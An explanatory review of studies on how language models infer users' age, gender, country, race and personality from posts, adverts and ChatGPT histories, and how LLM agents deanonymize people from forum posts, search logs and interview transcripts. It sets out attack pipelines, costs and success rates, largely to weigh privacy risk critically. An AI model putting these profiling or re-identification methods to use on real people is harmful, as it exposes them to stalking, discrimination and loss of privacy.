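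Many of the labels were also easy. The researchers rated 26% of the original 1,184 as explicit, as when a user writes "I am 19 years old", and another 47% as straightforward, as when a man mentions his wife. Reading a stated age requires no inference, but GPT-4 did more than copy stated facts, since it still got about 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had removed the place names.

Readers and models can also make the same mistake. If a woman asks for advice about beards on behalf of her husband, a hasty reader may label her a man, and a model that makes the same assumption is scored as correct. A second reader checked about a quarter of the data and agreed on 222 of 246 labels, which is evidence against carelessness but doesn't rule out shared assumptions. Labelling errors can also lower the model's score when its answer is right.

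The result holds up with better labels, at least for gender. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the tweets of 1,900 people from an academic competition that supplied each person's gender. GPT-4 identified gender correctly for 90% of them, while the best specialised program in the 2018 competition scored 82% on a different sample.

### Tests with people's own answers

Khan and colleagues tested how well a model could infer age and sex for 208 Reddit users who had stated them in their "flair", a short tag beside the username. They filtered direct statements of either trait out of the comments, then ran the method from *Beyond Memorization* with the newer GPT-4o, which got 92% of these traits right. A guessed age range counted as correct if it included the true age. The users had written 450 comments each on average, far more than most people in the earlier study.

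The researchers' own system, GraphProfiler, scored 85% and also shows which posts a guess came from. A language model reads each post separately and records the jobs, places, habits and relationships in it as points in a network, each linked to its post. For each attribute, the system retrieves the relevant part of the network and asks for a guess with citations. A typical guess cited about 3% of the user's posts, or roughly a dozen out of 450. Given only the cited posts, a model was right 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. Guessing sex at random would be right about half the time, so the model presumably declined to guess in most of the random-post cases. A person's age or sex therefore seems to show in a few posts, although removing those posts does not always hide it.

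Very short texts reveal much less. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models guess the traits of 1,000 American survey respondents from single tweets, which averaged 92 characters. Two of the models refused most of the time. The third, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right about gender 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing "female". It did slightly better than always giving the same answer on political ideology, and no better on age, income or education.

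An attacker may not need anything the person wrote. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used 435,314 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. The volunteers had installed a browser plugin and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert in words, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the user, and made an overall guess from the summaries. This can work because Facebook's software has already learned which adverts interest which people. The researchers compared the guesses with two baselines, drawn mainly from the Australian census.

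| Trait | Random guesses in census proportions | Always the most common census answer | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 36% | 75% |
| Age, in seven brackets | 15% | 21% | 41% |
| Education | 27% | 22% | 45% |
| Employment | 47% | 57% | 62% |
| Party preference | 20% | 3% | 40% |
| Income, in twelve brackets | 8% | 9% | 9% |

These baselines are too weak, because the volunteers were not typical Australians. If the census's more common gender was right for only 36% of them, always guessing the other would have been right for 64%, which reduces Gemini's gain on gender from 25 points to about 11. Only 3% of the volunteers supported the country's most popular party, so the gain on party preference is hard to interpret. The failure on income is clearer, although Gemini's wrong guesses were on average closer to the true bracket than either baseline's.

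The researchers also asked six people to guess the traits from 100 single sessions. This comparison is fairer than the one on Reddit because the people guessing did not also write the answer key. They got gender right 74% of the time, about the same as GPT-5 at 76%. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on education, by 51% to 34%, and on employment, by 53% to 38%. The tasks differed slightly, because the people saw the images while the models worked from written descriptions.

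### Reading the estimate inside the model

In these experiments, someone asked the model to guess. A chatbot may also form an estimate of its user when nobody asks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one in a chat version of Llama 2. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, in this case 5,120 at each layer for each word or piece of a word. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that give each number a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability:

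p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and σ converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Each probe separates one group, such as older adults, from the others.

Real chats with labelled users were not available, so the researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user was, for example, a man or a person of low income. After each conversation they added "I think the age of this user is", or the same phrase with another attribute, and trained probes on the activations at that point. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified age correctly 98% of the time, gender 94%, education 96% and social class 97%.

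A high probe score shows that the activations contain enough information to tell the groups apart. The added sentence could have prompted the model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made, but probes that read the end of the user's message, without that sentence, still scored 91 to 96%.

Such scores do not show whether the model uses the information, so Chen and colleagues shifted its activations towards one group or another and asked it 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the groups in at least 93% of pairs. When the activations were shifted towards low social class, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before. The test shows that the model's estimate of the user can change its answers when researchers alter that estimate strongly, but not how much it does so in normal use. However, one man in their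 user study kept getting suggestions for dresses while the probe classified him as a woman.

A readout also doesn't show that the estimate is correct. Nineteen people chatted with the system about clothes, travel and exercise, and after six turns the probes were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Guessing "adult woman with a degree" every time would have scored about 86%, because all nineteen had degrees, eleven were women, and probably all were in the "adult" bracket of 18 to 64. Over all turns, the probes were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

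A language model asked to write as a woman may have her ask about stereotypically female topics, so a probe trained on such invented conversations may detect stereotypes. To separate stereotypes from stated identity, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes only on introductions in which users either stated their group or gave no information. They then had simulated users mention foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. These mentions shifted the internal estimate in all three models tested, especially for gender and race. For some groups this happened even when the user had already stated a different identity. If a user introduced himself as a man and then asked about clothing design, for example, the model's estimate could change to woman. These models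 were small, and larger ones may use such clues better.

### Race is the least tested

Researchers have tested the inference of sex and age most thoroughly, using real text and labels that people supplied themselves. They have tested location mostly against readers' guesses. There is little evidence on income, and most of it is poor. Many studies have inferred race from names, but few from writing, and *Beyond Memorization* left race out of its Reddit test.

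*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) used voter files from Florida and North Carolina, in which people state their own race. From names alone, a language model was right up to 84.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for an older method that combines surname and neighbourhood. But many chatbot users never type their surname. The race labels in *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) were uncertain, because an assistant judged the race of 300 academics from their public profiles and could not decide for 63 of them. A model whose guesses match such labels has predicted how a person looks to a stranger, which may differ from how that person identifies.

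The study by Pagan and colleagues is a rare test of inferring race from real writing, using tweets by people who reported their own race. Claude was right 79% of the time, no better than guessing "white" every time, because 79% of the writers were white. It correctly identified 96% of the white writers, 17% of the Black writers, 22% of the Hispanic writers and almost none of the others. Race is hard to infer from a single tweet, though, and a long chat history might reveal much more.

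Dialect is the clue most likely to affect a model's guess about race. In African American English, "she be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working now. A model that has seen enough of this dialect can recognise it. But many Black Americans do not write this way to a chatbot, and many other people borrow phrases from the dialect, so a model relying on it would miss many Black users and misclassify some others. Place names are also an unreliable clue. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found parts of a model tied to Black identity that were also linked to words such as Mississippi, Jamaica and Nigeria, but a question about Mississippi is weak evidence of the asker's race.

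A clue to race can affect how a model treats a text even when the clue is a poor guide to who wrote the text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models rate texts containing names associated with different groups. Eighteen rated the texts as more aggressive when the names were associated with Black people.

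## How accurate are these inferences on real chatbot histories?

People write differently to a chatbot than on Reddit. They paste in code, ask for help with an essay or a rent dispute, and don't expect other people to read what they write. The most direct evidence on what such writing reveals comes from Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also gave their age bracket, gender and country in a survey. Having volunteers supply the answers themselves avoids the main weakness of the Reddit test, where two readers had supplied them.

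The volunteers came from Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and donated their histories in February 2026. The main test covers 1,057 people who had written more than ten messages: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. About two thirds are men and more than three quarters are under 35. The researchers acknowledge that Clickworker's members also tend to be fluent in English and technically minded. The results may therefore not hold for the average person in these countries.

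### What people tell ChatGPT

Before testing any inference, the researchers counted how often people volunteer personal information. They had a language model check the donors' 1.24 million messages for twenty categories of personal information, and it flagged 34.5% of the messages. Half of the donors had made their first disclosure within the first 14% of their chat history.

| Category | Share of the messages counted as personal |
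|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% |
| Physical health | 3.9% |
| Religion | 3.0% |
| Political views | 1.5% |
| Age | 1.5% |
| Gender | 0.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.1% |

The 34.5% is probably too high, because the sorting prompt told the model to treat every question as an implicit disclosure about the user. Under that rule, a biology student's question about diabetes could count as a fact about the student's health. The proportions in the table are more useful than the total. People state their gender in fewer than one message in a thousand, but they often talk about their work, habits and moods, which are clues a guesser can combine.

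The donors also showed no sign of becoming more careful. Personal messages accumulated at a steady rate throughout the average history, though some people may have become more guarded and others less so. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users, found that disclosure became more common over time.

### Ten more right in every hundred

For the inference test, Zaman and Garimella first used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model that Meta released in late 2024, to find and remove messages in which users described themselves, such as "I am 25", "as a mother" or "I am Christian". They then gave the rest of each person's history to a fresh copy of the same model. They prompted it as an "expert demographic predictor" to give two or three sentences of reasoning and then an answer. It had to choose from four age brackets and two genders, but it could name any country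 in the world.

The researchers report weighted F1. They calculate F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for each possible answer, then average the scores, weighting each by the number of people for whom that answer is correct.

| Trait | Llama 3.3, weighted F1 | Always the most common answer, weighted F1 | Always the most common answer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | 43% |
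| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 | 40% |

The model also did well better than feature-based baselines, which are simpler programs that predict a trait from measurable properties of the text.

Weighted F1 makes the gap on gender look larger than it is. Someone who always guesses "male" gets an F1 of zero for women, which lowers the weighted average to 0.52 even though the guess is right for 66% of people. The model was right for about 76%, so the gain in accuracy is about 10 points, not 24. With more than a thousand people in the test, a gain of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

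In a typical hundred of these users, 66 are men and 34 are women. Always guessing "male" would therefore be right for 66 users. The model correctly identifies 17 of the women but gets about 7 of the men wrong, so it is right for about 76.

The model's guess is more informative about a user when it is "female" than when it is "male". Before reading anything, an observer would give a member of this group a 66% chance of being a man. A guess of "male" raises that chance only to about 79%, while a guess of "female" raises the chance that the user is a woman from 34% to about 70%. That is a real loss of privacy for a woman who never mentioned her gender, but about three in ten of the users guessed to be women are men.

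GPT-4 inferred users' sex far more accurately in the Reddit test. The models and texts differ, but much of the gap is probably because the Reddit test left out users whose sex the readers could not work out. Zaman and Garimella's test includes people whose messages may contain no clue to their sex.

The first 5% of a history contained most of what the model could learn about gender and country. Donors had written about a thousand messages each on average, so 5% is about fifty messages for an average user and far fewer for a light one.

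### Women, Pakistanis and people over 45

The model made many of its errors on certain groups. It correctly identified only half of the 360 women as women and mistook 165 for men. It also misclassified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis. It did not correctly classify the age of any of the roughly 60 people aged 45 or over.

When the model named a country outside the four in the study, it nearly always chose a rich English-speaking one. It placed 113 of the 124 people it got wrong in this way in the United States or Britain. These errors also explain why the weighted F1 for country is 0.86 when only 81% of the answers were right. Calling a Nigerian "American" lowers the model's recall for Nigeria but not its precision for any of the four countries.

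To find out what lay behind the errors, one of the researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions:

| What the model saw | What it assumed |
|---|---|
| Technical topics, such as Linux, networking or finance | The user is a man |
| Advanced technical skill | The user is Western |
| Fluent English without local slang or currency | The user is American |
| Modern software, job hunting or short messages | The user is young |

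In almost every case where the model misidentified a woman as a man, its explanation mentioned technical content, often with the phrase "male-dominated". It placed users over 45 who discussed 3D animation or architecture software in the 25 to 34 bracket. It did the same with older people who wanted help with a CV.

The researchers point out that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, so these explanations are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of the assumptions may also be reasonable. Two thirds of the group are men, and if men wrote most of the technical messages, then "technical, so probably male" would be right more often than wrong. The assumption about age was not reasonable, since it missed everyone in the oldest bracket.

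Some of the confusion between countries arose simply because everyday Urdu and Hindi are similar, particularly when typed in Latin letters, and the model tended to assign anything South Asian to India. A reader from neither India nor Pakistan might make the same mistake.

### What the cleaning left in

Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities, such as people, places and organisations, before the test. But according to their methods section, they ran a program to detect named entities only on English messages, and only to count disclosures. To choose which messages the guesser saw, they used a different filter, meant to remove users' descriptions of themselves. Its instructions covered age, gender, family role, religion and background, but did not mention places. A request for a good dentist in Lahore does not describe the user, so it would probably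 have stayed in.

The country result therefore measures what a model can infer from logs in which users haven't stated who they are but may have named their city, their university or the rupee. Removing the place names would probably lower the score but not to the baseline, since GPT-4 could still locate many Reddit users without them.

A model can identify Brazilians without any place names, because they write in Portuguese. If all 205 Brazilians write in Portuguese, a guesser that answers "Brazil" for Portuguese and "India" for everything else would correctly place 661 of the 1,057 people, or 63%. Always answering "India" gets 43% and the model got 81%, so about half of the model's advantage could come from recognising one language. Among the other 852 people, the model was right about 76% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "India". This comparison slightly disadvantages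 the model, which was not told that India was the most common country or that only four countries were possible.

Grammar can also reveal a user's gender. A Brazilian woman writes "estou cansada" ("I'm tired"), while a man writes "estou cansado". Hindi and Urdu verbs also change with the speaker's gender. A filter looking for statements like "I am a man" could easily miss these cues, as well as a man's question about what to buy his wife. Scoring the English histories separately would show how much of the gender result depends on grammar.

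The researchers used the same model as filter and guesser so that the guesser could not detect a self-description that a weaker filter had missed. This was a sensible precaution, but the guesser still had an advantage, because the filter checked one message at a time against a short list of rules, while the guesser could combine hundreds of messages and use anything in them. Zaman and Garimella describe the result as leakage from style and topic alone, but the remaining messages probably also contained many ordinary facts.

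An earlier version of the paper also says that the 1,057 people in the test were those whose messages had all passed the filter, whereas the current version says that the researchers deleted the flagged messages and kept the people. The current account is easier to believe, because few people would write a thousand messages without once mentioning their age or calling themselves a parent.

### Would a stronger model do better?

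Stronger models would probably do better, at least where the clues are weak. Zaman and Garimella compared four open-weight models on 100 predictions for each trait. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 72% on country, 81% on gender and 76% on age. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 86%, 94% and 85%. These samples are small and the scores look too high next to the main results, but larger models had also done better on Reddit data. Llama 3.3 is two years old and well behind the best models. The researchers also ran it in a compressed form that uses less memory, which can reduce accuracy somewhat.

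Zaman and Garimella did not test any of the commercial models, so their study doesn't show whether those would do better or worse. A stronger model might identify a phrase as typical of Lagos where Llama identified only good English, and it might give less weight to an interest in Linux. It might also refuse to answer, as two of the three models did when Pagan and colleagues asked them about the writers of tweets.

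An attacker could also get more accurate results without a better model. Telling Llama that everyone lived in one of four countries should stop it from answering "American", which would correct at least some of those 124 errors. Letting it answer "don't know" would also help. The test required a guess about everyone, while an advertiser or a stalker could choose to act only on confident guesses, which are likely to be correct more often. But no model can infer a trait from messages that contain no evidence of it, and nobody knows how many of the histories lack such evidence.

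### Chats compared with searches

Companies have been building profiles from searches and viewing habits for two decades, so chat histories matter less if they only reveal the same things. To test this, the study also collected Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories from 212 of the Indian volunteers. Their survey also asked about religion, education, monthly household income and their vote in the 2024 general election.

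The detailed figures in the table below come from the earlier version of the paper, which scored the model too generously. The researchers showed the model the first 5% of a history, then the first 10%, and so on up to the whole, which gave it up to twenty guesses. They stopped as soon as a guess was right and counted the trait as correctly inferred. A person guessing gender by coin toss would be right within five tries 97% of the time. Llama tends to repeat its answer, so it gained less from the extra tries than random guessing would. Still, its weighted F1 for the full group was 0.90 for gender and 0.84 for age in the earlier version, compared with 0.76 and 0.51 in the current one.

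All four sources were scored the same way, so the table is still a rough guide to which source reveals more. The first column can be calculated only for age and gender, because the paper does not give group sizes for the other traits.

| Trait | Always the most common answer | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
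| Gender | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Religion | unknown | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Education | unknown | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Monthly income | unknown | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Vote in 2024 | unknown | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

ChatGPT histories revealed most about age, education and voting, while searches revealed more about gender, religion and income. The current version of the paper describes the same pattern for religion, income, age, education and voting. A likely reason is that people discuss their studies and opinions at length with a chatbot, but type short, specific queries into a search box, such as the opening hours of a temple.

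ChatGPT's high score for religion, 0.79, may be only slightly better than guessing. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and if the same was true of the volunteers, always answering "Hindu" would score about 0.71. The score of 0.92 from YouTube searches would still be well above that.

Because the scoring is so generous, the low scores are more informative than the high ones. The model had up to twenty tries to infer each person's vote from their chats, with only three options (the ruling party, the main opposition or another party). A score of 0.59 suggests that it never named the right option for roughly four people in ten. Income was nearly as hard to infer, with a score of 0.63 across four brackets. This fits the failure to infer income in the study of Facebook adverts, and it gives little support to the idea that anyone who runs a model over a person's chat history can learn about their finances.

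The model's stereotypes about women and older people can't be the whole reason that it missed so many of them in the ChatGPT histories, because it recognised more of the same people from their YouTube searches. Llama correctly inferred the gender of 21 of the 38 women from their chats and 34 from their searches. Of the 18 people aged 45 or over, it placed 3 in that age group from their chats and 12 from their searches. Many people may use ChatGPT for work and study, which reveal less about gender and age than the videos they look for.

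### Personality

Personality inferences are harder to check than those about age or gender, because the correct answer is a score on a questionnaire. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users, who also took a standard personality test. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the users lived in the United States and Britain. Zaman and Garimella took their twenty categories of personal information from the study by Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey.

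The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three levels on each of the "Big Five" traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness), rather than asking a chatbot to guess. The model beat random guessing in several cases but not all. One of the clearest results was for extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the three levels were equally common, accuracy would rise from 33% to 48%, so the model would still put just over half of users at the wrong level.

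The highest accuracy for any trait was 61%, according to Desmarais. The model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer histories. The 61% figure is the best result from many combinations of trait and topic, so it partly reflects luck and is a poor guide to how well the method would work on a new user. The researchers consider the risk to any one person fairly small and worry more about the use of such predictions on a very large scale, for example to spread propaganda.

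A much larger model might do better than RoBERTa, but the results so far are modest. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's test scores when it steered the conversation towards their personality. In more natural conversation, the correlation fell to 0.22, which means the estimates accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores between people. GPT-4 did markedly worse when it acted as an ordinary assistant. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested newer models on 555 real interviews and also found clear limits.

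Neither study of donated ChatGPT histories measured race. Zaman and Garimella asked for country and religion instead, and their filter removed messages in which users stated their ethnicity. They also asked the Indian volunteers about caste but decided not to have the model guess it, because they feared a published test would make automated caste profiling seem legitimate. How well a model can infer race from a long chat history is still unknown.

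## Can a chat log be traced back to a named person?

None of the guesses described so far links a chat log to a name, but reporters have named a person from a search log. In August 2006 AOL, then a large American internet company, posted three months of its users' searches on its research website. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), the release contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, with a number in place of each account name.

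User 4417749 had searched for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", for homes sold in one Georgia housing development and for several people with the surname Arnold. The New York Times used these searches to identify the user as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006), she recognised her searches when a reporter read some of them to her. Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so anyone who took her medical searches as facts about her would have been wrong.

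She could be identified because her account number linked all her searches, though no single search was enough to identify her. A chat account links a person's messages in the same way.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested an AI agent on the AOL data. The agent was a language model that could search the web and decide what to look up next. The researchers excluded search histories in which people had identified themselves, such as by searching for their own name, and chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public records. One in four is not the rate to expect for ordinary users, because the researchers chose histories that looked promising.

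### From film ratings to forum posts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran the largest tests of this kind, reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and usernames. An agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others, which is a recall of 67% at a precision of 90%. The cost was $1 to $4 a profile.

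An agent of this kind is hard to study because nobody can tell how much the search engine contributed to its results. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a four-stage attack, modelled on Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings.

The first stage, extract, turns writing into facts that a program can compare. A language model reads a user's posts and summarises their job, city, hobbies and opinions. The Netflix data was already in a form that a program could compare. In the search stage, a program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest. The Netflix attack scored candidates by shared films instead.

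In the reason stage, a language model reads the 100 closest summaries and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks the pick. The Netflix attack had no such stage and could only take the candidate with the best score. Finally, the calibrate stage determines whether the match is good enough to report. Narayanan and Shmatikov required a clear gap between the best and second-best scores, while Lermen and colleagues use the model's confidence or have it compare proposed matches in pairs.

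They tested this on 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The table shows the share of people found when the attacker requires a given level of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

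One or two more errors can change the last figure substantially, because it represents about 445 people and a precision of 99% allows only four mistakes alongside them. In its analysis of pool size, the paper reports 33.0% for what appears to be the same test.

The comparison with the older method is also somewhat unfair, since that method was built for film ratings and here had to work with a list of 332 attributes such as programming languages and employers. It still does well on film ratings. Ko and colleagues reran the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers and found that, with eight ratings, the old algorithm and GPT-5 both identified 98 to 99%. With only two ratings, GPT-5 identified 79% and the old algorithm 56 to 60%, while Claude 4.5 did no better than the algorithm. The main advance is therefore that a program can now read prose, whereas Narayanan and Shmatikov would have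 needed someone to turn each forum post into a row of a table.

How much a person has written matters as much as the method. Lermen and colleagues also divided the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a general film forum and those from several specialist ones, then tried to match each user's two sets of posts using only the films mentioned. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

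The test users were probably easier to find than most. People who link a forum account to LinkedIn aren't hiding their identity, and the cleaning left in their employers, universities, cities and colleagues' names. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people. Their own smaller tests give some reason to doubt this. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly, a precision of 72%.

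### When the person is not among the candidates

In the LinkedIn test, every person did have an account in the pool. A real attacker often can't know this, and a search for someone who isn't there can only end in no answer or a wrong one. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the pool. Of those targets, the attack matches a share R correctly and a share W to someone else. Of the targets who are not in the pool, it reports a match for a share F.

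Suppose R is 50% and W and F are both 1%, which would be a very good attack. The table shows the results for 10,000 targets.

| Targets who are in the pool | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The attack is equally good in every row. It makes 100 mistakes each time, but has fewer and fewer people to find.

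An attacker can reduce false matches by reporting only the surest ones. Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later period. They concluded that if only one target in 10,000 was in the pool, the attack would still find 9% of those who were, with 90% precision. That is a bold conclusion from a test with only 5,000 targets who were absent from the pool, because 90% precision would allow only about one false match per million absent targets. The attack must have made no false matches at that setting. But an attack with a true false-match rate of one in 5,000 would also make none in more than a third of such tests, and its precision with one target in 10,000 in the pool would be about 4%.

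π is high for programmers with LinkedIn pages but probably much lower for chatbot users as a whole, because many of them have never published anything that their chats could match.

### Interviews with scientists

Unlike chat logs, forum posts are public and written for strangers. The closest thing to chat logs in these studies is a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

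The day after the release, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told the company that some of the scientists were identifiable. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, explains that the interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result. A project can be a quasi-identifier because few people have used the same method on the same problem. Li found 24 transcripts that mentioned published work and had a model with web search look for it. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. For six transcripts, the model found a publication that matched in method, results, timing and team. Some were theses, which have one author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to those names, though the scientist's account of their own role may show which author they are.

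Other researchers have since tried the same transcripts.

| Researchers | Transcripts tried | Matches | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 of the 125 scientists | 6 | Li, by comparing transcript and publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 of the 125 scientists | 9 | The researchers, by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists | 6 | The researchers, from public records |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 people | 43 | Agreement between repeated runs |

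Nobody outside Anthropic has the real names, so all these matches are judgments. Lermen and colleagues used an agent that named 11 scientists, and they rejected two of the names because the transcripts contradicted the person's academic profile. The remaining nine are 27% of the 33 scientists they tried to identify and 7% of all 125. The other 92 had said too little about past research to be worth trying.

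Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, counted a match if at least three of four runs named the same person. This rule filters out random guesses, but a model can make the same mistake three times. Their 43 matches are 3.4% of all the interviews, and the rate was higher among the scientists.

To get firm answers, Wen and Li had a language model write 822 similar interviews based on real people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit. The best models named 47 to 48% of these people. Three models named 15 to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training, which shows how public these people were.

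On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, so being well known was not enough to be identified. When a model was confident, it was right about 90% of the time for professors and 48% for actors. Wen and Li's explanation is that a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while many actors share each film's cast list. The results for scientists are therefore weak evidence of how easily a model could identify a plumber or a shop assistant.

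Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The Personal Genome Project had defended its public profiles in a similar way. But participants in the workforce interviews were told in the script that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, and some of the scientists criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills. It seems unlikely that they all expected readers to be able to identify them.

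### Ordinary conversations

People don't usually open a chat by describing their career, but Ko and colleagues point out that an assistant asks follow-up questions. Someone who types "knee pain" into a search engine reveals little, but a chatbot may ask how it happened, and the answer can include a date, a place and a sport.

The researchers had 1,916 real ChatGPT sessions from their own group, which had at most twelve members who could have written them. A model chose 30 conversations that touched on private matters, and the researchers masked the names, email addresses and file paths. An agent with web search then read the conversations together and named one person, who was a member of the group. It combined a rough location, an employer, a research topic, details of a publication and the timing of some events with people's public career histories. Ordinary chats can therefore be traced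 to a name, but the one confirmed case is again a researcher, and most of the other conversations narrowed the search only to a broad group.

An earlier study, *Developing Story* (2024), used another method to trace some conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models, to two news agencies. The match was easy because the agencies had published the chatbot's text as articles on their websites.

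A chat can also be traced to an account rather than a public page. Some services forward messages to AI companies without the sender's name or internet address. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a provider could link these anonymous chats to earlier ones from the same person's account. Their program compared embeddings of the anonymous chats with those of the older chats. It correctly linked at least one chat for 50 to 75% of about 30 coding-assistant users, and for about 10% of WildChat users, where random guessing would have reached 1% at most.

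At the same setting, the program wrongly linked a chat for 10% of the people who had no earlier chats on file. If half of the anonymous WildChat users were new, there would be at least as many false links as true ones. The coding result is more worrying, probably because programmers keep returning to the same project. These links lead to accounts, not names, but a provider that knows who holds an account can then name the person behind the chat.

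### Guessed traits as quasi-identifiers

Much of what a model extracts from a chat is inferred, and these inferences can serve as the first step of a linkage attack by giving the attacker details to search with. If a model infers that the writer is a nurse in Leeds, it has produced two quasi-identifiers, which an attacker can use just as Sweeney used a postcode and a birth date.

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, estimate how far the traits in a text narrow the search:

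k = n × p

Here n is the population size, p is the share of people with all the traits, and k is the number of people who fit. This is the k in k-anonymity, except that it counts real people instead of rows in a table.

Estimating p is difficult because traits tend to go together. Autistic people are more likely than others to have social anxiety, so a user who has mentioned one reveals less by mentioning the other. Zheng and colleagues use a language model to put the traits in order and estimate how common each one is among people who have the earlier traits it depends on. For 73% of texts, the result was within a factor of five of a careful human estimate. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) applies the same method to questions people send to language models, with traits such as being a nurse, living in Austin and being pregnant.

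The nursing student with the mouldy room might hint at a city, a childhood home and a hospital unit in later chats. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes that the guesses go wrong independently.

| What the model infers | Share of remaining candidates who fit | Candidates left | Chance that the guess is right | Chance that the student is still among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
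| Lives in Britain | – | 70,000,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Nursing student | 1 in 700 | 100,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Lives in Leeds | 1 in 50 | 2,000 | 85% | 68% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 60% | 1,200 | 90% | 61% |
| Woman | 90% | 1,080 | 90% | 55% |
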